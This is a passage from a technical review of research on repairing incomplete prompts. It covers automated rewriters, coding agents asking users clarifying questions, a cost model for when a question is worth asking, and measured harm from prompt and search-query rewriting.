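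AGOPS rejects a prompt if λ exceeds a threshold between 0.25 and 0.45, depending on the dataset. Richter and colleagues set the thresholds so that nearly all of the original full descriptions would pass. The rewriter has up to eight attempts, and if all of them fail, the solver receives the original question. A second filter rejects phrases such as "The final answer is".

These checks catch copying better than paraphrase. A prompt asking whether Jay will be ready after 5 hours would suggest the answer, yet share only a few short sequences with a long worked solution. Richter and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they also asked another model to reconstruct the reference answers from the prompts. For the maths and medical questions, it did no better with AGOPS prompts than with the original full descriptions. This is reassuring but does not rule out subtler hints.

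It did better on the Python tasks, where AGOPS also scored 10.6 points higher than the full descriptions. The original descriptions leave out some oddities of the reference programs. In one task, a function that checks whether a text represents an integer must return "None" rather than "false" for an empty text, which nobody could infer from the description. Stating this requirement makes the prompt more complete, but also reveals part of the reference program.

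The guidelines can also help a solver decide what to ask the user. With a guideline in its instructions, the solver gained about 33 points on the Python tasks and 14 on school maths after up to ten rounds of conversation. The simulated user answering its questions could again see the reference answer.

### Repairing descriptions with worked examples

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris et al., 2025) presents SpecFix, which relies on the short input-output examples that many programming tasks include. It needs neither a reference solution nor a user.

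1. A model writes 20 programs from the description.
2. SpecFix runs them on a set of test inputs and groups together the programs that give the same outputs.
3. It checks each group against the examples in the description. If all the programs behave alike and pass every example, it leaves the description unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it selects the largest group that passes every example. If no group does, a model corrects a program from the largest group until it passes.
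5. A model compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes a small change to the description that allows only the selected behaviour. SpecFix then tests the new description in the same way, for up to three rounds.

SpecFix measures disagreement by semantic entropy,

SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. It is zero when all 20 programs behave alike. The second measure, example consistency, is the average share of the examples that the programs pass.

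One task asks for the surface area of a square pyramid, given its base edge and "height". All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 took this to mean the vertical height. For a base edge of 3 and a height of 4, they returned about 34.6, but the example in the description requires 33. That is the area if 4 is the slant height, measured up the middle of a triangular face:

3² + 2 × 3 × 4 = 33

SpecFix corrected a program to match the example, then changed "height" to "slant height" in the description. Every program generated from the revised description was correct. A careful reader could have worked out the intended meaning from the example, so the repair mostly made explicit what the user had already implied.

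In another task, only 2 of 20 programs applied two changes to a text in the right order. SpecFix chose those two because they passed the examples, while a majority vote would have chosen the wrong behaviour.

Across four models and three benchmarks, SpecFix modified 43.58% of the descriptions. Pass@1 rose by a relative 30.9% on the modified descriptions and by 4.09 percentage points overall. If scores on the others did not change, the overall gain implies a rise of roughly 9 points on the modified ones. Descriptions repaired using one model also raised other models' scores by an average of 10.48%.

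An earlier version of the study, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the examples matter. In one test with GPT-4o, reducing disagreement alone raised pass@1 by 0.9%, matching the examples alone raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. More agreement did not always mean better code. GPT-4o changed 120 descriptions from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Its programs then disagreed less on more than 80% of them, but on average the repair raised the score for only 31 and lowered it for 17.

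SpecFix cannot detect a fault when all the programs agree and pass the examples. Richter and Papadakis found that programs often agree even when the description is faulty. If Jay's question were a programming task, an example with the answer 5 hours could expose programs that ignored the melting. But if no snowballs melted in the example, programs with and without the melting rule would both pass.

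Most MBPP+ tasks have only one example, which can leave many such gaps. Ordinary requests may have no examples, since developers rarely state the desired behaviour. Without an example, SpecFix can only make the model consistently use its most common interpretation.

### Where the missing content comes from

In an earlier version of their paper, Jia and colleagues also tested a rewriter without this machinery. They asked each model to decide whether a description was ambiguous and, if so, to rewrite it using the most likely interpretation. Scores fell in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by up to about 3 points. GPT-4o rewrote 82.5% of the MBPP+ descriptions, which suggests that it often rewrote text that was already clear enough. These models are old, and a stronger one might guess better, but it still couldn't check its guesses against what the user wanted.

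The successful methods all had such a check or a source of facts. Yang and colleagues' validators came from a list of requirements that people had judged important. AGOPS gave the rewriter a reference answer, and SpecFix used examples of correct behaviour. Without a test, an evaluator or a writer who already knows the missing content, a rewriter can only guess what to add.

Developers use the same prompt many times, so it is often worth the effort to write validators that reveal missing requirements. They can rerun these validators after every change to the prompt or the model. A person with a one-off question rarely has tests or a reference answer. If the missing detail is not in a project file or an earlier conversation either, the system has to ask the person for it.

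## Asking the user for what is missing

Elicitation, or asking the user for missing requirements, works only if the model notices that something is missing, asks for the right thing and uses the answer. If each of these three steps succeeds 80% of the time, elicitation fills only about half of the gaps (0.8³ = 51%).

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately unclear coding problems, gives the example of a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder began with side issues, such as the structure of the items, and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the list by ID in ascending order.

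### Questions about shortened software issues

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested all three steps on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request on GitHub. GPT-4o shortened every issue to a summary that was meant to be too vague to solve, and the summaries kept about 18% of the original words on average. Six models then worked under three conditions:

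- **Full:** the complete issue, with no questions allowed
- **Hidden:** the summary, with no questions allowed
- **Interaction:** the summary, with an instruction to question a simulated user, at most three times.

GPT-4o also played the user. It had the complete issue, the developers' discussion of it and a list of the files that needed changing. It was supposed to reply "I don't have that information" to any question these didn't answer.

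Every model did significantly better with questions than without them, but significantly worse than with the complete issue. The resolution rates below are recalculated from a breakdown of the interaction results.

| Model | Resolved with questions | As a share of the full score | Implied full score | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 69% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | – | – | 6.0 |
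| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | 80% | 50% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | 80% | 35% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% | 12% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 9% | 2.6 |

Elsewhere, the study reports lower rates for Claude Sonnet 4 (41.8%) and Qwen 3 Coder (46%). The higher figure for Sonnet 4 is more plausible because it implies a full score close to the 70.4% that Sonnet 4.5 reached in a later study.

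The abstract reports a gain of up to 74% from interaction. An earlier version of the study, *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), shows that this is the relative gain for Claude Haiku 3.5. A gain of that size implies that Haiku resolved about 16% of the tasks without asking questions, so asking recovered roughly 60% of the performance it had lost by working from summaries.

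The summaries were vaguer than most naturally incomplete issues, which more often include code or error messages. The simulated user also had information many real users would lack about which files to change.

### Noticing the gap

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave models either a complete or a shortened issue and let them decide whether to ask questions. They tested three prompts: a neutral one that allowed questions if anything was unclear, a moderate one that told the model to check for gaps first, and a strong one that described questions as vital to success. The last two columns show the errors each model made with its most accurate prompt.

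| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, moderate | Accuracy, strong | Gaps missed | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 31% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

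A model that always asked, or never did, would score 50%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama asked about almost everything. Encouraging the models to ask had no consistent effect, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the encouragement grew stronger. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so a model that read the code before asking may have been recorded as failing to notice the missing information.

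The wording of the prompt can still matter a great deal. Scale AI told the coding agent Codex that it would fail if it did not ask, and tightened the rule on when it could settle a doubt from the code instead of asking. Codex's average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and its pass@3 from 7.3% to 53.3%, so it could evidently ask useful questions but did not do so by default.

### Asking well and using the answer

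The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, sometimes about details that were in the code. DeepSeek-V2's questions were often too technical for the person who had reported the problem. Llama asked general questions, such as whether there were any workarounds, and got little information from the answers.

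To measure how much a model learned, Vijayvargiya and colleagues converted its information before and after the questions into two lists of numbers, Q and P, and calculated

distance = 1 − (P · Q) / (|P| |Q|)

A larger distance suggests more new information. Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.179 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171, although Qwen asked roughly 50% more questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 were almost equal, at 0.136 and 0.135, yet Sonnet 3.5 resolved far more tasks. That gap must come from how the two models used the answers or from their general coding ability. The measure is crude, because an irrelevant detail can change the distance as much as an essential one.

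Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code for the files it needed to change even after the user had told it which ones they were. It resolved 52% of the tasks for which it had obtained file locations and 55% of the others. Tasks were not randomly assigned to these two groups, and the model may have asked for locations on harder tasks.

In web search, noticing that information is missing and asking for it do not always go together either. The Decoder describes a test in which Qwen3.6 Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of them led to progress. MiniMax M2.7 asked far more often, but only 60.7% to 66.5% of its questions led to progress.

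### A separate agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split the work between two agents. One monitors the progress of the task and looks for missing information, while the other explores and edits the code. They tested the system on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study, gives these resolution rates:

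| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent recovered 41% of the loss and the pair 94%. This may be partly because the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already committed to a solution, while the pair asked most of theirs in the early and middle stages. The second agent also uses extra computing, which could account for some of the gain.

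The pair was good at judging when to ask. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it asked no questions on 156 of the 500 tasks. It resolved 120 of those 156, and the agent that could not ask resolved 121. On the other 344 tasks, it asked an average of 3.06 questions. The published percentages imply that it resolved 66.0% of those tasks, compared with 44.5% without questions. Kimi K2.6 asked more than three times as many questions overall and reached the same total score.

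### Results for newer agents

*CONTRA* (2026) compared methods of choosing questions with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allowed each method five questions per task. It reports that Edwards and Schuster's method and simply telling a model to ask when it needs to both often miss necessary questions. Its own method generates a wide range of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With all four models, this method had the best balance between finding necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

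*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On tasks that involve finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. The agents asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about one the user had already stated.

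Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement on these tasks, they eventually met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%). They met the same requirements 61% of the time when working from the original request. The simulated users caused some of the failures, because 9% of their answers contradicted the task. Current agents can therefore still fail at every step, although these results come from a different kind of work than software repair.

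### Interviewing the user before the first answer

PAWNI, an interviewing system that Sankar and colleagues tried on four people, asks its questions before the user sends anything to the solver. The questions are meant to produce a prompt that covers 18 elements. Eight are essential: the role the model should take, the context, goal, task, input format, output format, final deliverable and constraints. The other ten include tone, audience, examples and model settings.

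1. PAWNI tidies the request and decides whether it is complex enough to need an interview.
2. It searches the web for good practice on that kind of task.
3. It compares the request with the 18 elements and asks multiple-choice questions, about nine at a time. It stops when it has all the essential elements or the user ends the interview.
4. It drafts an answer, has four language models criticise the draft, and uses their comments to write the final prompt. If the prompt scores below 8 out of 10, PAWNI revises it, for up to three rounds in total.

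Sankar and colleagues argue that rewriting improves the wording of a request, and asking the user its content. This is consistent with the information limit described at the start and is a good reason to treat the two repairs as complementary.

PAWNI mixes the two. It makes assumptions about any of the ten non-essential elements the user doesn't specify, and its web search adds further material. Some of this could count as inventing requirements by Sankar and colleagues' own standard. Covering all 18 elements also doesn't show which omissions matter, since models often get things like format right without instructions.

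In the evaluation, each participant did one complex task with a commercial chatbot and repeated it in a later session with PAWNI. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Chatbot alone | With PAWNI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt elements present, from a list of 10 | 42.5% | 91.3% |
| Task criteria met | 70% | 100% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 39.6 | 21.7 |
| Messages to the chatbot | 6.25 | 1 |
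| Total time | 44.0 minutes | 46.5 minutes |

The single message came after an interview that averaged 36 questions. Only one participant finished faster with PAWNI, and the group rated how acceptable the waiting time was at 3.5 out of 7.

Sankar and colleagues call the results exploratory. With four participants, even a unanimous improvement gives a two-sided p-value of 2/2⁴ = 0.125. They also say that the fixed order of the sessions put PAWNI at a disadvantage because participants already knew the task the second time. The order seems more likely to have helped PAWNI, since someone who has spent an hour on a task should be better at answering questions about it. The participants themselves judged whether the output met the criteria.

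### Checklists compared with questions

Users who already know their requirements can state them without being asked. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt: a short raw prompt, a version improved with a checklist, and the raw prompt with an instruction to ask questions first. The checklist covered the model's role or rules, the context and the answer format. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each attempted eight tasks in summarising, explaining, planning and coding with each kind of prompt, producing 72 outputs, 24 per kind.

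The researchers scored each output from 0 to 2 on completion, correctness, compliance and clarity, for a maximum of 8.

| Prompt | Average score | User messages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Questions first | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The checklist prompts also contained details that the raw prompts lacked. One raw prompt was "Generate code for user input." The checklist version asked for a Python program that tests whether a text is a palindrome, ignoring spaces and letter case. The gain therefore comes partly from someone having decided what the task was and added the missing details. The study doesn't count the time spent writing the checklist prompts.

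Much of the difference between checklists and questions came from Grok, which scored 7.38 with checklists and 5.50 with questions. Claude scored slightly higher with questions (7.38) than with checklists (7.25). One person operated each model, and the scoring was not blind. The comparison supports stating known requirements at the start, but it provides little evidence about users who don't know what to include. Ghosh suggests questions may still be useful for them.

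### When is a question worth its cost?

Ghosh notes that many users expect a useful response quickly, and every question delays it. A user may also not know how to answer a question, or may lose patience and stop replying. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one, so experiments of this kind probably overstate the benefit of asking.

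The alternative is to risk a wrong guess. A question is worth asking if

w × f × L > c

where w is the chance that the guess would be wrong, f is the chance that asking would correct it, L is the cost of a wrong answer and c is the cost of the question.

Take the 100 people who send the snowball question without mentioning melting. The guess of 3 hours is wrong for 10 of them, so w = 0.10. Suppose that a question takes half a minute and corrects 80% of the wrong guesses. It is then worth asking if a mistake costs more than

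0.5 / (0.10 × 0.80) = 6.25 minutes

If Jay would spot the mistake at once and add the melting rate himself, the model should answer without asking. But if he trusts the answer, he will have only 36 of his 60 snowballs after 3 hours and will need another 2 hours to finish. Asking about melting would then save an average of 9.6 minutes per person, even though 90 of the 100 people gain nothing from it. If real users gave a usable answer only 30% of the time, the delay caused by a wrong answer would have to be longer, about 17 minutes, for asking to break even.

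Edwards and Schuster's results allow a similar estimate for programming. On the 344 tasks where the pair of agents asked questions, the resolution rate rose by 21.5 points. If each of the 3.06 questions per task took a developer two minutes, asking would save time overall when a failed task wastes more than about 28 minutes. If a real developer's answers brought only half the gain, that threshold would be nearly an hour. On the other 156 tasks, the system lost almost nothing by not asking, so questions there would probably have wasted the developer's time.

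Some systems use a simpler rule. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a model rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and asks whenever the rating reaches a fixed threshold. This rule ignores how serious a mistake would be, so it treats a 10% risk the same whether the request is about snowballs or a visa. It also fails when the model is confident in the wrong reading, as in semantic collapse. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, instead uses the expected value of a question to decide what to ask and when to stop.

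A model can also answer and state its assumption: "3 hours, if none of the snowballs melt." Jay can read this in a few seconds and correct the mistake before he starts. Stating the assumption is less useful when an agent acts before the user reads it, for example by booking a flight that the user can't cancel.

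## When a rewriter changes the request

A rewriter that can't ask the user questions has to decide what the user left open, and the user may never see those decisions. Some rewrites fail because they list too many requirements, wrap a problem in a story that doesn't suit it or copy a mistake from an earlier reply. Others read well but describe a slightly different task, because the rewriter added an unwanted detail, replaced an exact term or guessed wrongly about what the user left open. Researchers have measured the damage from such changes in image generation and document search.

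### Matching a target image

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, for *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In total, 3,750 people wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

In the first experiment, 1,893 participants each tried to reproduce a target image, such as a woman with a shopping basket. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three systems:

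- DALL-E 2
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to use the prompt as written
- DALL-E 3 with its default rewriting, in which GPT-4 reworded every prompt, typically adding detail, before the image model received it.

Participants did not know that a model might rewrite their prompts. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and measuring how similar the images were to the target, with 1 as a perfect match.

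Compared with DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 raised the average similarity by 0.0164 with the hidden instruction, but by only 0.0069 with the default rewriting. Rewriting therefore removed

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 = 58%

of the benefit of the newer model (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%).

Summaries of the study can make it unclear what the 58% refers to. MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models* describes it as a drop in performance "relative to the baseline DALL-E 3 group". The similarity score itself fell by only 0.0095, though the gain from the upgrade had also been small. An earlier version of the study, *As Generative Models Improve, We Must Adapt Our Prompts* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), gives average scores of 0.669 for the hardest target and 0.892 for the easiest, so the drop was between 1% and 1.5% of a typical score.

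Rewriting may do somewhat more harm than the experiment measured, because the experiment compared heavy rewriting with light rewriting rather than with no rewriting. Even with the hidden instruction, GPT-4 changed 59% of the prompts it was supposed to leave alone, though it changed them less than it did without the instruction. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the final prompts averaged 77 with the instruction and 44 without it.

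Participants in the two DALL-E 3 groups wrote prompts of similar length, so the loss probably doesn't come from less detailed requests. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. They do not report how often this happened or which changes did the most harm.

Even sensible additions are risky when only one picture is right. If a rewriter adds five details and each has an 80% chance of matching the target, the chance that all five match is

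0.8⁵ = 33%

A participant could see the resulting image and adjust the next prompt, but GPT-4 would then rewrite that one too.

The participants' own wording mattered. When the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, similarity rose by 0.0084, about half of the full gain. The other half came from participants adapting their prompts to the newer model, mostly by describing the target in more detail. The rewriting reduced similarity by slightly more than this adaptation had increased it.

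### Designing a logo

In the second experiment, 1,857 participants used the same three systems to design a logo from a short brief. One brief was for a brewery logo with a pine tree, hops and barley. GPT-4.1 nano chose the logo in each pair that better suited the brief. The researchers then converted the wins and losses into a strength score for each logo.

DALL-E 3 outscored DALL-E 2 by 0.8075 without the default rewriting and by 0.8337 with it. The gain was 3.2% larger with rewriting, but the confidence interval runs from −5.6% to 12.1%, so there may be no effect at all. If the scores use the usual logarithmic scale, a logo that is d points ahead wins with probability

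1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A typical DALL-E 3 logo would then beat a typical DALL-E 2 logo about 69% of the time without rewriting and 70% with it.

Many different logos can satisfy the same brief, so an added detail seldom makes the result wrong as long as the pine tree, hops and barley remain. The rewriter also had less to spoil, since the way participants adapted their prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain from DALL-E 3. However, besides differing in how open the task was, the experiments took place 18 months apart and used different scoring methods. People disagreed so much about the logos that the researchers relied on a model's judgements instead.

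Jahani and colleagues write that rewriting can modestly improve performance "when aligned with task objectives". They did not tell the rewriter what the user was trying to do in either experiment. Both used the same default rewriting, and only the task changed. It remains untested whether GPT-4 would have done less damage if told that the user was copying a picture.

The closest evidence comes from a side experiment in the earlier version. The researchers showed each target image to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, and asked it to write a prompt that would recreate the image. On the easiest target, the resulting images had an average similarity of 0.944, compared with 0.892 for participants' images. A model can evidently write a good prompt when it can see the target, but a rewriter usually has only the user's words. Telling it that the user wants an exact copy would give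 it a reason to add less, but wouldn't tell it what the picture contains.

### Rewriting search queries

A chatbot that searches for documents may rewrite the user's question before searching. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, tested this with dense retrieval, which represents queries and documents as lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. A small model, Ministral 8B, rewrote each query once, with instructions to preserve the intent, improve clarity and add relevant context.

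The table shows the relative change in a score that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Kotte used two retrieval models, MPNet and BGE, each with and without extra training on financial questions.

| Collection | Queries | Average change | Range across four setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (personal finance) | 648 | −9.0% | −10.9% to −6.1% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 300 | +0.3% | −1.1% to +2.1% |
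| TREC-COVID (pandemic research) | 50 | +5.1% | −0.7% to +10.6% |

The loss on FiQA is well established. With MPNet, it was still 8.0% when Ministral ran at temperature 0, and 7.7% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries instead. The gain on TREC-COVID is less certain because it was measured on only 50 queries and is no longer significant after a correction for testing three collections.

Individual queries show what went wrong and right.

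| What the rewriter changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "transfer" stock into a retirement account → "rollover" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "taking over payments" → the same, "in e-commerce platforms" | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| "1099 paper form" → "Form 1099-NEC" | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| doing your "homework" on stocks → "independent research" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "2019-nCOV" → "COVID-19" | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| "rapid testing" → "rapid diagnostic tests" | 0.21 | 0.54 |

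The question about payments concerned personal finance, so the rewriter had invented a setting. The tax query was about printing 1099 forms in general, and the rewriter narrowed it to one type. But replacing "homework" with "independent research" was a fair paraphrase, and the search still failed because the relevant document uses the phrase "doing your homework". A rewrite can therefore make a search fail even if the user would have approved the new wording.

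Kotte argues that rewriting helps when it moves a query towards the vocabulary of the documents and hurts when it moves the query away. Replacing words doesn't by itself explain the results, because about 95% of rewrites replaced words whether the search improved, got worse or stayed the same. On FiQA, the share of a query's words that also appear in the relevant documents fell from 56.4% to 55.0%, a significant but small drop.

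The individual examples support Kotte's explanation better than the TREC-COVID averages do. In queries that improved, the replacement words were on average 1,153 times as common in the collection as the words they replaced, compared with 2.7 times in queries that got worse. A few extreme cases like "COVID-19" produce most of that difference. The medians are 2.54 for queries that improved and 1.99 for queries that got worse, and queries with unchanged results had a higher median than either, at 2.81.

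### Predicting which rewrites will do harm

Rewriting made results worse for 35.3% of the FiQA queries. Kotte also tried two instructions that gave the rewriter different amounts of freedom. The minimal one, which required it to keep technical terms, names, numbers and acronyms exactly and add no new constraints, made results worse for 23.6% of queries. The free one, which allowed it to expand and clarify, did so for 42.4%. These rates count any drop in score, however small, and leave out the queries that improved. Kotte doesn't give average scores for the two instructions, so even minimal rewriting may have been worse than none.

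A system could avoid some of this harm if it could identify which queries not to rewrite. Kotte trained a simple statistical model to predict harm from three signals: the change in the share of query words found in the relevant documents, the proportion of new words in the rewrite, and the change in length. Its AUC on FiQA was 0.593, meaning it rated a randomly chosen harmful rewrite as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

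At the chosen threshold, the model caught 86.5% of the harmful rewrites, but only 38.9% of the rewrites it flagged were harmful. These rates imply that it flagged about 509 of the 648 rewrites to catch 198 of the 229 harmful ones. It therefore left most queries unchanged, and its results on FiQA were almost the same as with no rewriting. The table gives the scores with MPNet, out of 100.

| Policy | Average | FiQA | SciFact | TREC-COVID |
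|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite every query | 55.4 | 44.8 | 65.5 | 55.9 |
| Rewrite nothing | 55.6 | 50.0 | 65.6 | 51.3 |
| Rewrite unless the model predicts harm | 56.3 | 49.9 | 65.3 | 53.7 |
| Rewrite only on TREC-COVID | 57.2 | 50.0 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| Perfect choice for every query | 60.4 | 53.0 | 68.9 | 59.4 |

The prediction model did not perform significantly better than never rewriting on any collection. It also had an unfair advantage, because its first signal requires knowing which documents are relevant. A real system would not have this information, so it would have to estimate the signal, for example from the documents that the original query finds, and would probably do worse.

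Kotte concludes that even perfect choices would add only about 3 points. That is true of FiQA and SciFact, but on TREC-COVID the possible gain is 8.1 points. Better prediction could therefore be worthwhile for collections with inconsistent terminology.

### Checks a system could run

One precaution is to give the solver the user's original text alongside the rewrite. Two-step Rephrase and Respond does this, and so do some StoryCoder prompts. Attaching the original problem to the story helped closed models more than the story alone did. A search system could run both versions of a query and merge the results, but Kotte tested only choosing one version or the other.

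Sometimes the system should use only the original prompt. *DEsignBench* (2023) recommends telling ChatGPT to repeat an image prompt exactly when the user wants to change only a few words or recreate an earlier picture. But GPT-4 changed 59% of prompts despite a similar instruction, which suggests that it is safer for the software to bypass the rewriter.

A system can also require the rewriter to preserve exact terms. *PromptSMC* (2026) includes an instruction for image prompts that forbids changes to objects and their number, colours and positions. The nearest thing to a test of this is Kotte's minimal instruction, which lowered the harm rate by 11.7 points compared with the default. But it also banned new constraints and asked for a similar length, so the benefit may not come from the preserved terms. Preserving exact terms would also have blocked the helpful change from "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19".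 Adding the common name next to the original would avoid this.

Software can enforce part of this rule without relying on the rewriter. For Jay's snowball problem, it could check that 20, 2, 15 and 60 all appear in the rewrite. This would catch the change from 15 minutes to 50, which a limit on the edit rate can miss, but it would not catch a swap of the 20 and the 2. Neither Kotte nor Jahani and colleagues tested such a check.

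A rewriter could also list any assumptions it adds separately from the user's words. A rewrite of Jay's incomplete question could end with "Assumption added by the rewriter: no snowballs melt." The solver could then give that assumption less weight than Jay's own conditions, and Jay could correct it. DALL-E 3 returned the rewritten prompts to the researchers' software, so an application could have shown them to users. Neither study tested whether labelling or showing the additions helps.

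Kotte's results favour deciding whether to rewrite by type of task or document collection rather than query by query. Rewriting only on TREC-COVID gave the best average of the practical policies in the table, but Kotte chose that rule after seeing the results on the same queries. A developer would have to choose the rule on one sample of past queries and confirm it on another.

Those samples need to be fairly large. With MPNet, the average gain on the 50 TREC-COVID queries was 4.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 9.4. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so halving it would take about 200 queries.
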